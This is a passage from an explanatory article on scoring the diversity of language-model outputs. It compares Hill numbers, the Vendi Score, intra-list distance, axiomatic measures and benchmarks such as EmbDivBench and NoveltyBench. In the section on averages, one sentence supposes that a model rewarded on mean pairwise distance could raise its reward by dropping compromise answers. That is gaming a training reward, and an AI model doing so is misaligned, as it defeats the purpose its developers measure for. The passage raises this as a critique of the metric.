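At order 0, the formula divides each share by its ordinariness and adds the results: 0.5/0.625 + 0.25/0.5 + 0.25/0.25 = 2.3. Order 1 gives 2.13. At order 2, the average ordinariness is 0.5 × 0.625 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.5. Its reciprocal is 2, so at this order the eight answers are as diverse as two equally common arguments with nothing in common.

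The order-2 score is closely related to an older index, the quadratic entropy that the statistician C. R. Rao proposed in 1982:

Q = Σ pᵢ pⱼ (1 − Zᵢⱼ), with D₂ = 1/(1 − Q)

Rao's index, Q, is the average dissimilarity of two random draws. For the eight answers, Q is 0.5, twice the 0.25 that Stirling's formula gave for the same distances, because Stirling's formula counts each pair once and Rao's counts it in both directions. Converting Q to an effective number makes differences near the top of the scale easier to see. For example, a rise in Q from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the effective number from 10 to 20.

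Accounting for similarity between species can reverse which of two communities is measured as more diverse. Leinster describes counts of butterflies in an Ecuadorian rain forest, where the canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey at every order when all species were treated as equally distinct. Giving species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5 made the understorey more diverse than the canopy at most orders, because most of the canopy butterflies belonged to three species of a single genus.

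### The Vendi Score

Leinster and Cobbold's measure can also be used without grouping the outputs, by treating each of the n outputs as its own kind with a share of 1/n. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, start from the same table of similarities between outputs but calculate an effective number differently. They divide the table, K, by n and find the eigenvalues of the result. Multiplying certain lists of numbers by a matrix scales every number in the list by the same factor, and these factors are the matrix's eigenvalues.

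For two outputs with similarity s, the matrix K/2 has the rows (1/2, s/2) and (s/2, 1/2). Multiplying it by the list (1, 1) returns the same list scaled by (1 + s)/2, and multiplying it by (1, −1) returns that list scaled by (1 − s)/2. These two eigenvalues add up to 1, as shares do, so Friedman and Dieng put them into the order-1 Hill formula:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Here λᵢ are the eigenvalues. With s = 0 they are 1/2 and 1/2, and the score is 2. With s = 1 they are 1 and 0, and the score is 1. With s = 0.5 they are 3/4 and 1/4, and the score is 1.75. Leinster and Cobbold's measure gives 2/(1 + s) = 1.33 for the same pair. The method requires a table with no negative eigenvalues. Cosine similarities always meet this condition, but ratings from an LLM judge may not. For example, a judge might rate A and C as wholly different but B as 0.8 similar to both, which produces a negative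 eigenvalue.

In *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) prove that if every pair of outputs is either identical or wholly different, the non-zero eigenvalues are exactly the shares of the kinds. In that case, the eight answers have eigenvalues of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and five zeros, and the Vendi Score is 2.83. Because eigenvalues can stand in for shares, they define Vendi scores of every order by putting the eigenvalues into the general Hill formula.

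When clean air and safety have a similarity of 0.5, the two approaches give different results:

| Eight answers, sorted by argument | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill numbers (no similarity) | 3 | 2.83 | 2.67 |
| Vendi scores | 3 | 2.58 | 2.29 |
| Leinster and Cobbold's measure | 2.3 | 2.13 | 2 |

At order 2, Leinster and Cobbold's measure is the reciprocal of the average similarity, and the Vendi score is the reciprocal of the average squared similarity. Squaring turns 0.5 into 0.25, so moderate similarities lower the Vendi score less than they lower Leinster and Cobbold's measure. At order 0, the Vendi score only counts non-zero eigenvalues, so here it ignores the similarity. An "effective number of arguments" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports the formula and the order.

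Friedman and Dieng's main argument for using eigenvalues is that they take account of how features combine. Suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if they share both argument and tone, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. One set contains a formal and a chatty answer for each of two arguments, clean air and safety. Another contains two formal answers about clean air and two chatty ones about safety. The average similarity is 0.5 in both sets, and Leinster and Cobbold's measure gives 2 for both at every order. The Vendi Score is 2.83 for the first set, which has four combinations of argument and tone, and 2 for the second, which has two.

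Averages can also hide duplicates. In a comparison of models that generate molecules, one ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by the Vendi Score. Most of its molecules were unlike each other, but it also produced clusters of identical or nearly identical ones.

Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity, because small orders are more sensitive to rare kinds. In one of their examples, four kinds of very unequal size scored only about 3 at order 1. For detecting duplicates they recommend infinite order, where the score depends only on the largest eigenvalue. Their evidence comes mostly from images and molecules, so the best order for text may differ. Random noise can score highly at any order, and Friedman and Dieng advise pairing the score with a measure of quality.

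### Small samples hide rare kinds

All of these formulas describe the collected outputs, which may be a poor guide to what the model would produce if asked many more times. An argument that appears in 5% of a model's answers has a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample of ten. Suppose a model gives one argument 60% of the time and eight others 5% of the time each. On average, ten answers would contain 4.2 different arguments, fifty would contain 8.4, and a hundred would contain almost all nine.

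Comparing counts from samples of different sizes is therefore unfair. Leinster gives the example of one survey that finds 10 species among 50 animals and another that finds 18 among 100. Rarefaction, the usual remedy in ecology, asks how many kinds the larger sample would probably have contained if it had been as small as the other. For a random subset of m items out of N, the expected number is:

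Σ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, m) / C(N, m)]

Here Nᵢ is the number of items of kind i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the subset contains no items of kind i.

The sixteen answers about the city centre contain four arguments, while the original eight answers contain three. A random eight of the sixteen must include clean air, because only five answers don't mention it. Safety and lost trade, with two answers each, each have a 77% chance of appearing, and access for disabled residents has a 50% chance. A random eight therefore contains 1 + 0.77 + 0.77 + 0.5 = 3.04 arguments on average, or 3.03 before rounding the chances, so the larger set has almost no advantage once the sample sizes match.

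Higher orders depend less on rare kinds and so change less with sample size. At order 2, most of the remaining bias comes from comparing answers with themselves. Without those comparisons, the original eight answers form 28 pairs, of which 8 share an argument. The reciprocal of 8/28 is 3.5, more than the three arguments in the sample. That is reasonable as an estimate of the model's diversity, because so few repeats suggest that more answers would contain new arguments. With only eight answers, though, the estimate is very rough.

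For scores that use similarities, researchers can draw many random subsets of the same size and average their scores. Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that the error in the entropy behind the Vendi Score shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of outputs, so halving the error takes about four times as many outputs. Rarefaction cannot reveal kinds that nobody has observed, but someone studying a language model can usually collect more answers, while getting more observations is much harder for an ecologist counting butterflies.

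### What the similarities decide

The table of similarities makes the score less sensitive to how someone divides answers into kinds. Suppose a reader splits the four clean-air answers into two about asthma and two about climate change. The order-2 Hill number rises from 2.67 to 4, although the texts are the same. If the reader also gives the two new arguments a similarity of 0.9 and every other pair of arguments a similarity of 0, the score rises only to 2.76. Leinster and Cobbold designed their measure to do this because biologists often reclassify species.

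But someone still has to choose the 0.9. The similarity between clean air and safety shows how much can depend on one such number:

| Similarity of clean air and safety | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-2 score of the eight answers | 2.67 | 2.29 | 2 | 1.78 | 1.6 |

When the similarity between clean air and safety is 1, the score equals the stance score, because these are the two arguments for closure. Raising the similarity from 0 to 1 gradually moves the measure from counting arguments to counting sides. It can also change which of two sets is rated more diverse. A set with five clean-air answers and three about lost trade scores 1.88, which is lower than the score of the original eight answers if the similarity is below 0.625 and higher if it is above.

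Leinster replies that ignoring similarity is also a choice, because it sets every similarity between different kinds to 0. To make the numbers more concrete, he suggests deciding how many effective kinds, d, an equal mixture of two kinds should have, then setting their similarity to 2/d − 1. Someone who counts an equal mixture of the clean-air and safety arguments as 1.5 arguments would set their similarity to 1/3. This makes the judgement easier to discuss, but two people can still disagree about the value of d.

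Researchers who take similarities from embeddings avoid this discussion but don't settle the question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas had a median cosine similarity of about 0.7. If every pair of different ideas had a similarity of 0.7, Leinster and Cobbold's measure could never exceed 1/0.7 = 1.43, however many ideas there were. Researchers can rescale the similarities first, but they then have to choose the scale. The result also depends on which kind of similarity they measure. Friedman and Dieng compared image captions by their overlapping words and phrases, and five human captions of the same picture scored 4.88 out of 5 on average. The captions' wording was almost entirely distinct, though they presumably said much the same thing.

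The similarities also determine which mixture gets the highest possible score. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, prove that for any symmetric table of similarities, one mixture maximizes Leinster and Cobbold's measure at every order. With a similarity of 0.5 between clean air and safety, the best mixture gives each of them 2/7 of the answers and lost trade 3/7. Leinster and Meckes also show that the best mixture can leave out some kinds. If "close it only at weekends" has a similarity of 0.6 to both full closure and no closure, and those two have a similarity of 0 to each other, the best mixture is half full closure and half no closure. Four answers of each kind score 2 at order 2, and adding two answers that propose weekend closure lowers the score to 1.81.

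## What goes wrong when distances are turned into one score?

Adding the weekend-closure answers lowers the score because a compromise resembles both of the positions it lies between. Some simpler measures penalize compromises even more. Instead of sorting outputs into kinds, many researchers compute a distance between every two outputs, usually from embeddings. Ten answers give 45 distances, which the researchers then have to reduce to one number. Researchers who study recommender systems, the programs that choose which films, products or news articles to show a user, have worked on this problem since the early 2000s, because a list of ten nearly identical films helps few people.

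### Averages, minimums and topic lists

Their most common score is intra-list distance, which language researchers call mean pairwise distance:

ILD = Σ dᵢⱼ / [n(n − 1)/2]

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j, n is the number of items, and the sum counts each pair once. Dispersion, a less common score, is the smallest distance between any two items. Suppose that clean air and safety are 0.5 apart, as before, and that all other pairs of different arguments are 1 apart. The eight answers about the city centre then have an intra-list distance of 16/28 = 0.57. Their dispersion is 0 because at least two answers give the same argument.

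A recommender also has to show people things they want. Carbonell and Goldstein's maximal marginal relevance, from 1998, builds a list one item at a time and picks whichever remaining item has the highest value of:

(1 − λ) · relevance − λ · similarity to the most similar item already chosen

The designer sets λ between 0 and 1, and a higher value favours diversity. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the list already contains one answer about clean air. A second answer about clean air, with a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 to the first, scores −0.025. An answer about lost trade, with a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.3 to the first, scores 0.2, so it comes next in the list. Later systems use the same step-by-step method with other diversity scores, including intra-list distance.

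Topic-coverage measures avoid distances and check which topics from a known list appear. Clarke and colleagues proposed one of these, α-nDCG, for search engines in 2008. An item earns one point for each topic it covers, but every earlier item on the same topic multiplies that point by 1 − α. The measure then divides each item's points by log₂(rank + 1), so that early items count for more, and divides their sum by the highest possible sum. With α at 0.5, a list of arguments about clean air, clean air and lost trade scores 0.85. Moving lost trade up to second place raises the score to 0.88, and replacing the repeated argument with one about safety raises it to 1. The drawback is that someone has to supply the list of topics. Distances are popular partly because they don't need one.

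### Why averages favour the extremes

Suppose each answer about the city centre is a point on a line from 0 (no closure) to 1 (full closure). One set of four answers has two at each end (0, 0, 1, 1), and another includes two compromises (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Most people would call the second set more diverse, but the mean distance between its answers is lower, at 0.56 compared with 0.67 for the first.

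This happens because moving the answer at 1/3 to 0 brings it 1/3 closer to one answer but takes it 1/3 further from each of the other two, so the average distance rises even though the set now contains a duplicate. Moving the answer at 2/3 to 1 raises the average again. A model whose training reward was mean distance could therefore increase its reward by dropping its compromise answers.

Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, examined how well, in general, a set chosen for one of these scores does on the other. A set chosen for dispersion achieves at least d/D of the best possible mean distance, where d is the distance between its closest pair and D is the largest distance in the whole collection. This is because its mean distance is at least d, and no set can have a mean distance above D. There is no such guarantee for the dispersion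 of a set chosen for mean distance. The proof uses a line with many identical points at each end and single points in between. Its smallest case is the example above, where the set with the best mean distance has a dispersion of 0.

Dispersion works poorly when all the items fall into two tight clusters far apart. Any three items include two from the same cluster, so dispersion is tiny for any list of three or more. A list split evenly between the clusters therefore scores about the same as one taken almost entirely from a single cluster.

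Ohsaka and Togashi then checked whether these worst cases occur in real data. They used 3,000 films from MovieLens, a film-rating site, and 720 magazine subscriptions from Amazon. For each collection, they calculated distances twice, once from which users had rated which items and once from the overlap in genres or categories. They built lists of up to 128 items by repeatedly adding whichever item most improved the chosen score. The table shows how each list did on the score it wasn't built for, as a share of what a list built for that score achieved, averaged over list lengths.

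| Source of distances | Dispersion of lists built for mean distance | Mean distance of lists built for dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, ratings | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| MovieLens, genres | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Amazon, ratings | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Amazon, categories | 0.38 | 0.98 |

Choosing items to maximize dispersion lowered mean distance only slightly, but choosing them to maximize mean distance produced near-duplicates. With MovieLens genres, the list built for mean distance contained two films with identical genres by the time it reached 23 items. Mean distance was also a poor way to tell a carefully chosen list from a random one when the distances came from genres or categories. Random films reached 88% of the mean distance of the optimized list, and random magazines reached 97%.

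As a compromise, Ohsaka and Togashi propose Gaussian intra-list distance. It is still an average over pairs, but it first replaces each distance d with:

√(2 − 2 · exp(−d² / 2σ²))

This value levels off once d is well above σ, so moving a distant pair further apart adds almost nothing, while moving a close pair apart still adds a lot. The score ranks sets as mean distance does when σ is very large, and as dispersion does when σ is very small. On the line from 0 to 1, the set with compromises scores higher when σ is 0.5 (0.90 against 0.88) and lower when σ is 0.6 (0.79 against 0.82). Lists built for the Gaussian score reached at least 97% of the best mean distance on both collections. They reached 82% to 93% of the best dispersion in three of the four cases, but only 36% with Amazon ratings.

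In one experiment, Ohsaka and Togashi recommended 50 films to each of 2,800 users, weighing relevance against diversity. When they gave relevance high priority, dispersion fell to 0 partway through most users' lists. From then on no film could improve it, so the program picked the remaining films for relevance alone, and some users got much less varied lists than others. With the Gaussian score, the diversity of the lists differed less between users.

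They conclude that intra-list distance is unsuitable for building or evaluating lists, and that dispersion often works for building them but not for evaluating them. The Gaussian score can't be used to evaluate lists instead, because they recalculate σ from each list, so two lists' scores are not on the same scale. Nobody rated the lists for diversity in these experiments. The objection to near-duplicates is plausible for short lists of films, but it depends on what the list is for.

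### Diversity with a democratic aim

News recommendation shows how much the purpose matters. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, argue that scores such as intra-list distance apply equally to music and online dating, and so have no connection to the reasons a democracy might want varied news. They start from four theories of democracy and work out what each would ask of a recommender:

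- A liberal recommender helps people follow their own interests, even if these are mostly cat videos and celebrity news.
- A participatory one gives everyone the same important topics and reflects how common each opinion is in society.
- A deliberative one gives competing opinions equal space in an impartial tone.
- A critical one gives extra space to marginalized people and opinions, often in emotional language.

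From these they derive five measures. Calibration compares the recommended articles with what the user has read before. Fragmentation measures how little different users' news stories overlap. Activation measures how emotional the articles are, as a rough proxy for whether they prompt people to act. Representation compares the mix of opinions with a target mix. Alternative voices takes the share of minority-group mentions in the available articles that the recommender shows, and divides it by the same share for majority groups. If the recommender shows 10 of 100 minority mentions and 20 of 400 majority mentions, the result is (10/100)/(20/400) = 2.

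Representation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ is the target share of opinion i and qᵢ is its share in the recommendations. It equals 0 when the target and recommended shares match. Suppose three quarters of the available articles support closing the city centre to cars. For a list of eight recommendations, the participatory target is 6 supporting and 2 opposing, the deliberative target is 4 and 4, and the critical target is 2 and 6.

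| Recommended articles | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for, 2 against | 0 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 4 for, 4 against | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 2 for, 6 against | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0 |

Each list is the best possible under one theory. The first and third lists have the same mean distance, since both contain the same number of differing pairs. Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of theory to the media company and don't rank the theories themselves.

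Later work turned these ideas into a framework called RADio, with scores from 0 to 1. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that these scores have no inherent "good" or "bad" value. *D-RDW* (2025), for example, aims for recommendations that diverge strongly from the available articles, because those articles mention political parties unevenly. Someone following the participatory model would usually want the opposite. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) describes a version, RADio*, that also accounts for each article's rank in the list.

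These measures also have technical problems. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that finding and labelling opinions in articles is hard even for people, and that counting mentions of minorities does not show whether they speak for themselves or are portrayed negatively. Kullback–Leibler divergence also treats every two opinions as equally different, so closing the city centre at weekends would be no closer to closing it completely than keeping it open would be. If the available articles misrepresent society, a selection that matches them would reproduce the error.

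### Three requirements that common measures fail

Mathematicians and computer scientists have taken a more abstract approach and asked what any sensible score must do, whatever its purpose. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Measuring Diversity: Axioms and Challenges*, propose three requirements, or axioms, for sets of a fixed size:

- Monotonicity: if some distances grow and none shrinks, the score must rise.
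- Uniqueness: if a copy of another item replaces an item that has no copy, the score must fall.
- Continuity: very small changes in the distances must cause only very small changes in the score.

The third axiom rules out a score that counts distinct items and uses mean distance only to break ties. Such a score would satisfy the first two axioms. But if one of the 0s and one of the 1s in the set 0, 0, 1, 1 moved very slightly, the set would get full credit for four distinct items.

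None of the existing measures that Mironov and Prokhorenkova examined satisfies all three axioms. The table lists the ones most relevant to text.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | yes | no | yes |
| Dispersion | no | no | yes |
| Share of distinct items | no | yes | no |
| Determinant of the similarity table | no | no | yes |
| Vendi Score | no | no | yes |
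| Leinster and Cobbold's measure | yes | no | yes |

The counterexample for mean distance has sixteen points in a square with sides of 1. Four points in each corner give a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while an even grid gives 0.71. Dispersion fails monotonicity because a single duplicate keeps it at 0, however far apart the other items are. *Selecting a Maximum Solow-Polasky Diversity Subset in General Metric Spaces Is NP-hard* (2026) states that dispersion satisfies a weaker form of the axiom, in which larger distances may leave the score unchanged but can't lower it.

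Some recommender systems use the determinant, a single number calculated from the whole similarity table, as a diversity score. For three items with pairwise similarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, the determinant is 0.278. Raising the lowest similarity to 0.3 makes the items more alike, but the determinant rises to 0.312.

More surprisingly, the Vendi Score, the effective number based on eigenvalues, can fall when a point moves away from all the others. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place three points on a circle and use cosine similarity. The second point is 0.6 radians from the first, and the third is 1.4 radians further on. Moving the third point another 0.1 radians away from both of the others lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916.

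The score falls because the first and third points were already more than a right angle apart. Their similarity was −0.42, and the move lowers it to −0.50. With cosine similarity, the Vendi Score depends on how evenly the embeddings are spread across different directions, and opposite directions count as the same direction. Two exactly opposite embeddings therefore have a Vendi Score of 1, the same as two identical ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to one request usually have clearly positive similarities, so this failure should be uncommon among them.

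Leinster and Cobbold's measure satisfies monotonicity but fails uniqueness. Suppose three points lie along an arc, with the second 1.1 radians from the first and the third 0.4 radians beyond the second. Making the second point a copy of the third raises the order-2 score of the set from 1.53 to 1.70, because the second point is now farther from the first. The same tendency to score extremes higher lowered the score of the weekend-closure answers.

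Other researchers use different lists of requirements. *PLDiv* (2026) checks measures for several properties, including monotonicity and how they handle duplicates. It reports that the Vendi Score does not generally satisfy monotonicity and handles duplicates properly only with certain similarity functions.

### The axioms leave out balance

Users of diversity measures disagree about whether a score should reflect balance, one of Stirling's three properties, and a measure that satisfies these axioms can't reflect it. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that under uniqueness and continuity, the score can't depend on which items have copies. If answers with the same argument count as exact duplicates, a set with four answers about clean air, two about safety and two about lost trade must score the same as a set with six, one and one.

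That suits someone collecting arguments for a debate, but not someone checking whether a model keeps repeating itself. A Hill number of order 1 or 2 does respond to the extra clean-air answers, so it can be the right choice for that check even though it breaks an axiom.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova also constructed two measures that satisfy all three axioms. For each subset size from two items upwards, the simpler measure takes the largest product of pairwise distances that any subset of that size gives, and it then adds up these products. In the set 0, 0, 1, 1, the best pair contributes 1, and every larger subset contains a duplicate and so contributes 0, for a total of 1. In the set 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, the best pair contributes 1, the best three points 0.22 and all four points 0.02, for a total of 1.24.

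Both constructions are NP-hard to compute, so no known method is fast enough for large sets in general. For ten answers, a computer only has to check 1,013 subsets. A bigger problem for small sets is that the products shrink quickly. If all ten answers are 0.3 apart, the best pair contributes 0.3, the best three answers 0.027 and the best four 0.0007, so the largest subsets barely affect the score. Mironov and Prokhorenkova offer a variant that fixes this by taking a root of each product, but they did not test any version on real data.

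### Overlapping volumes

They left open whether a measure that satisfies the axioms could also be quick to compute. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (Ban, Roh and colleagues, October 2026) answered part of the question. Its measure works for embeddings and other points in Euclidean space, where distance is the straight-line distance between coordinates.

Each point gets an identical mound, highest at the point itself and with a volume of 1. The score is the total volume that the mounds cover, with overlaps counted once. Two identical points share a single mound and score 1, while widely separated points add almost 1 each, so the score works as an effective number. For two points at distance r, it is:

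1 + r / √(r² + 4σ²)

The width of the mounds, σ, determines how far apart two points must be to count as distinct. At a distance of 1, two points score 1.89 if σ is 0.25 and 1.24 if σ is 2.

The choice of σ greatly affects the score for text. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are 0.77 apart. They count as 1.84 texts when σ is 0.25 and as 1.19 when σ is 2. When σ is 0.25, even two rewordings with a similarity of 0.9 count as 1.67 texts. The axioms hold for every σ, so they can't be used to choose one.

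Ban and colleagues can compute the score exactly in up to three dimensions, but text embeddings usually have hundreds, so they estimate the score by random sampling. The program picks one of the n mounds at random, picks a random position inside it, and then checks mounds at random until it finds one that contains the position. The average number of checks equals the score, which is n if no mounds overlap and one if they all coincide.

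The estimate is fast, but it varies from run to run, so it doesn't satisfy the axioms. This variation could hide small differences. In two tests that Ban and colleagues designed to expose flaws in other measures, the exact score moved in the right direction but by only 0.3% and 0.4%, which an estimate with a 1% margin of error could miss. The question also remains open for distances that don't come from points in Euclidean space, such as an LLM judge's ratings.

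Ban and colleagues also measured how often the older measures fail. They divided the embeddings of 50,000 photographs into sets of ten and stretched one distance at a time while holding the others fixed. When they stretched each distance as far as geometry allowed, the determinant fell in 88% of cases and the Vendi Score in 34%. For small stretches, the Vendi Score fell in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and even after the largest stretches its typical fall was only 0.045%. Replacing one image with a copy of another had the wrong effect on mean distance in 19% of cases and on the Vendi Score in 2%.

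A failed axiom shows that a measure can go wrong, but not how often or by how much. Errors in the Vendi Score were mostly rare or tiny, but duplicates regularly caused problems for mean distance. The figures changed with the similarity scale that Ban and colleagues chose, and they may differ for text.

### A test of 21 measures

Su and colleagues took an empirical approach with their benchmark, EmbDivBench. They collected 21 measures that work on embeddings and checked whether each one ranks datasets correctly when variety, balance or disparity changes and the other two stay the same. Every dataset has 10,000 items, and each test uses five levels of diversity:

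- For variety, the number of categories rises from 10 to 50.
- For balance, the items range from an even spread over 50 categories to a heavy skew, with half of them in one category.
- For disparity, the 50 categories belong to between 10 and 50 broader groups. More groups should mean that the categories are less alike.

One version of the benchmark uses artificial points, and the other uses sentences from Wikipedia, with article topics as the categories and broader subject areas as the groups. The measures use only the embeddings. Su and colleagues score each measure by the rank correlation between its results and the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match, and average the scores over five repetitions.

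Six measures reached at least 0.9 for all three properties on the artificial points, but none did on the Wikipedia sentences. Disparity was the hardest property in both versions, and no measure responded to only one property. Mean pairwise distance did well on the artificial points, but its average correlation fell by about half on Wikipedia, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

Mean distance does poorly on the variety test, probably because of how the test is designed. The test always has ten broader groups, so about 90% of pairs come from different groups regardless of the number of categories. Going from 10 to 50 categories only moves about 8% of pairs from the same topic to related topics. This barely changes the average, and accidental differences between topics can easily hide the change.

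Graph Entropy was the best overall measure on Wikipedia, with an average correlation of 0.88. For each item, it divides the distances to all other items by their total and calculates the Shannon entropy of the resulting shares, then adds up the entropies for all items. The Vendi Score averaged 0.77 and is Su and colleagues' second choice when no single property matters most. For variety, they recommend Chamfer Distance, the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour. For both variety and disparity, they recommend MST Dispersion, the length of the shortest network that connects all the items.

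The recommended measures have weaknesses that the benchmark was not designed to find. Graph Entropy uses only the proportions between distances. If every two of ten answers are 0.05 apart, it gives the same score as if every two were 0.9 apart, so ten close paraphrases could tie with ten unrelated answers. Chamfer Distance is 0 whenever every answer has an exact copy, no matter how many different answers there are. Applying some of the measures to the four answers on the line shows how far they disagree:

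| Measure | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Chamfer Distance | 0 | 0.33 |
| MST Dispersion | 1 | 1 |
| Graph Entropy | 2.77 | 4.10 |
| Geometric Kernel Diversity, σ = 0.25 | 1.89 | 2.66 |
| Geometric Kernel Diversity, σ = 2 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

The choice of embedding model also changed the results. With a model that captures writing style, the measures could not detect differences in topic, as Su and colleagues expected. But results also varied among models built to capture meaning. Mean distance was weak on both variety and balance with one model, reasonable on both with another, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third. Graph Entropy scored higher than MST Dispersion on disparity with the main model, 0.80 to 0.68, but lower when Su and colleagues averaged over three models, 0.61 to 0.70.

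EmbDivBench takes its correct answers from topic categories, which limits how far its results apply to model outputs. A sentence in favour of prisons and one against them would belong to the same category, so a measure can score high without detecting differences in stance or argument. Some differences, such as formality, don't form categories. The labels are also imperfect. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences and found that 17.9% were not really about their assigned topic. For example, a sentence about where an inventor of metal detectors had studied was filed under prisons. These errors were about equally common at every level of diversity, so they probably did not favour any particular order.

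The size of the datasets is also a problem when comparing only a handful of answers. A few odd sentences hardly affect a score computed over 10,000 items, and even the rarest of 50 topics can have many examples. But if there are only ten answers, a single duplicate or outlier can determine the result. Graph Entropy and MST Dispersion are also sums that grow with the number of items, so their scores can be compared only between sets of the same size.

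## Which measures agree with people about meaningful difference?

Topic labels can show whether a measure reacts to a change of subject. Most users care about other differences, such as whether a second answer gives them anything the first did not. To find measures that detect such differences, researchers compare the scores with people's judgements. Some ask people to write sets of answers that are deliberately varied or repetitive, and others ask people to judge answers written by models.

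### Distances and groups

Graded measures of meaning usually average the distances between embeddings. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) applies the same averaging to the scores from any program that rates how similar two sentences are.

Measures that sort answers into groups need a rule for when two answers are equivalent. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are therefore equivalent. The team labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers by this rule and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to predict the labels.

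A chatbot's score is the number of groups that its ten answers to one prompt fall into. The classifier goes through the answers in order and compares each with one randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does.

Zhang and colleagues also combine this count with quality. They imagine a user who reads one answer at a time and asks for another with probability p, which they set to 0.8:

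utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · uᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, and uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, or 0 if the answer repeats an earlier one. Suppose a model gives two equivalent answers about clean air, each with a quality of 8, and then one about lost trade with a quality of 6. The utility is 0.41 × (8 + 0 + 0.64 × 6) = 4.85. If the answer about lost trade comes second, the utility rises to 5.25, because more users would still be reading at that point.

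The scores depend on the classifier, which agreed with the team's labels on 79% of 100 pairs kept out of training according to the main text, and 71% according to the appendix. Its errors add up because an answer starts a new group only if the classifier judges it different from every existing group. If the classifier misjudged 20% of pairs at random, ten equivalent answers would form about 2 groups on average, and ten entirely different answers would form only about 5.5. Its real errors must be less random than that, since the average scores of the 20 models in the benchmark ranged from 1.76 to 6.74, which extends beyond both figures. Still, small differences between models may come from the classifier.

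### Sets that people wrote to differ in meaning

Tevet and Berant wanted sets of answers whose diversity they knew in advance. They asked crowdworkers for five answers to a prompt, with content as different as possible. The same workers then picked one of their answers and rephrased it five times, producing a second set that varied in wording but not in meaning. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", the first set includes "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while the second includes "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

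The researchers collected 100 sets of each kind for each of three tasks: ending a short story, replying to an online comment and completing a sentence from its first three words. Ten other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the kind of set.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Sentence completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
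| BERTScore | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Model trained on human similarity ratings | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human raters | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The highest possible correlation here is 0.87, because there are only two kinds of set, equally common, and a graded score without ties can't do better even if it separates them perfectly. The raters were therefore close to perfect on story endings. On replies they barely beat the embeddings, and even with the best possible cut-off their ratings sorted only 81% of the sets correctly. Some of the sets of replies may not have turned out as the instructions intended.

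Distinct-n did better than chance, although the workers had tried to vary their wording in both kinds of set. Tevet and Berant point out that people can easily change the wording without changing the content, but can hardly do the reverse. They therefore selected 3,000 sets from a larger collection so that distinct-n no longer predicted the kind of set. On samples of these sets, embeddings scored 0.68, 0.60 and 0.75 on the three tasks, compared with 0.78, 0.70 and 0.84 for human raters. Embeddings therefore detect differences in meaning that distinct-n misses, though not as well as people do.

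### What affects people's ratings

Many studies raise the sampling temperature to get more varied answers. Tevet and Berant varied it from 0.2 to 1.2 and measured how closely each diversity score correlated with it. In this test distinct-n did best, with correlations of 0.76, 0.89 and 0.91 on the three tasks, compared with 0.69, 0.81 and 0.79 for human raters. They conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of the text. In one example, a model had to finish a story about a fire next door. At a temperature of 0.25 it mostly wrote "It was a fire." At 1.1 its endings included "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was."

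As that second ending suggests, the human correlations may also be lower because raters don't give credit for nonsense. In a pilot, graduate students gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written. In the main experiments, Tevet and Berant had each worker rate one answer's quality, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. That may not have removed the bias completely. When workers instead chose the more diverse of two sets, their choices followed temperature about as well as the automatic scores did, so people can see the effect of temperature when they have two sets to compare.

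How researchers ask the question matters in other ways too. One rating for a whole set of replies tracked temperature better than ten ratings of pairs (0.81 against 0.74) and cost about a third as much. Workers found sets of more than ten answers too hard to rate. They also struggled to judge wording separately from meaning. When Tevet and Berant asked only about form, the ratings still correlated at 0.35 to 0.56 with whether the content was varied.

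### Paraphrases and nonsense

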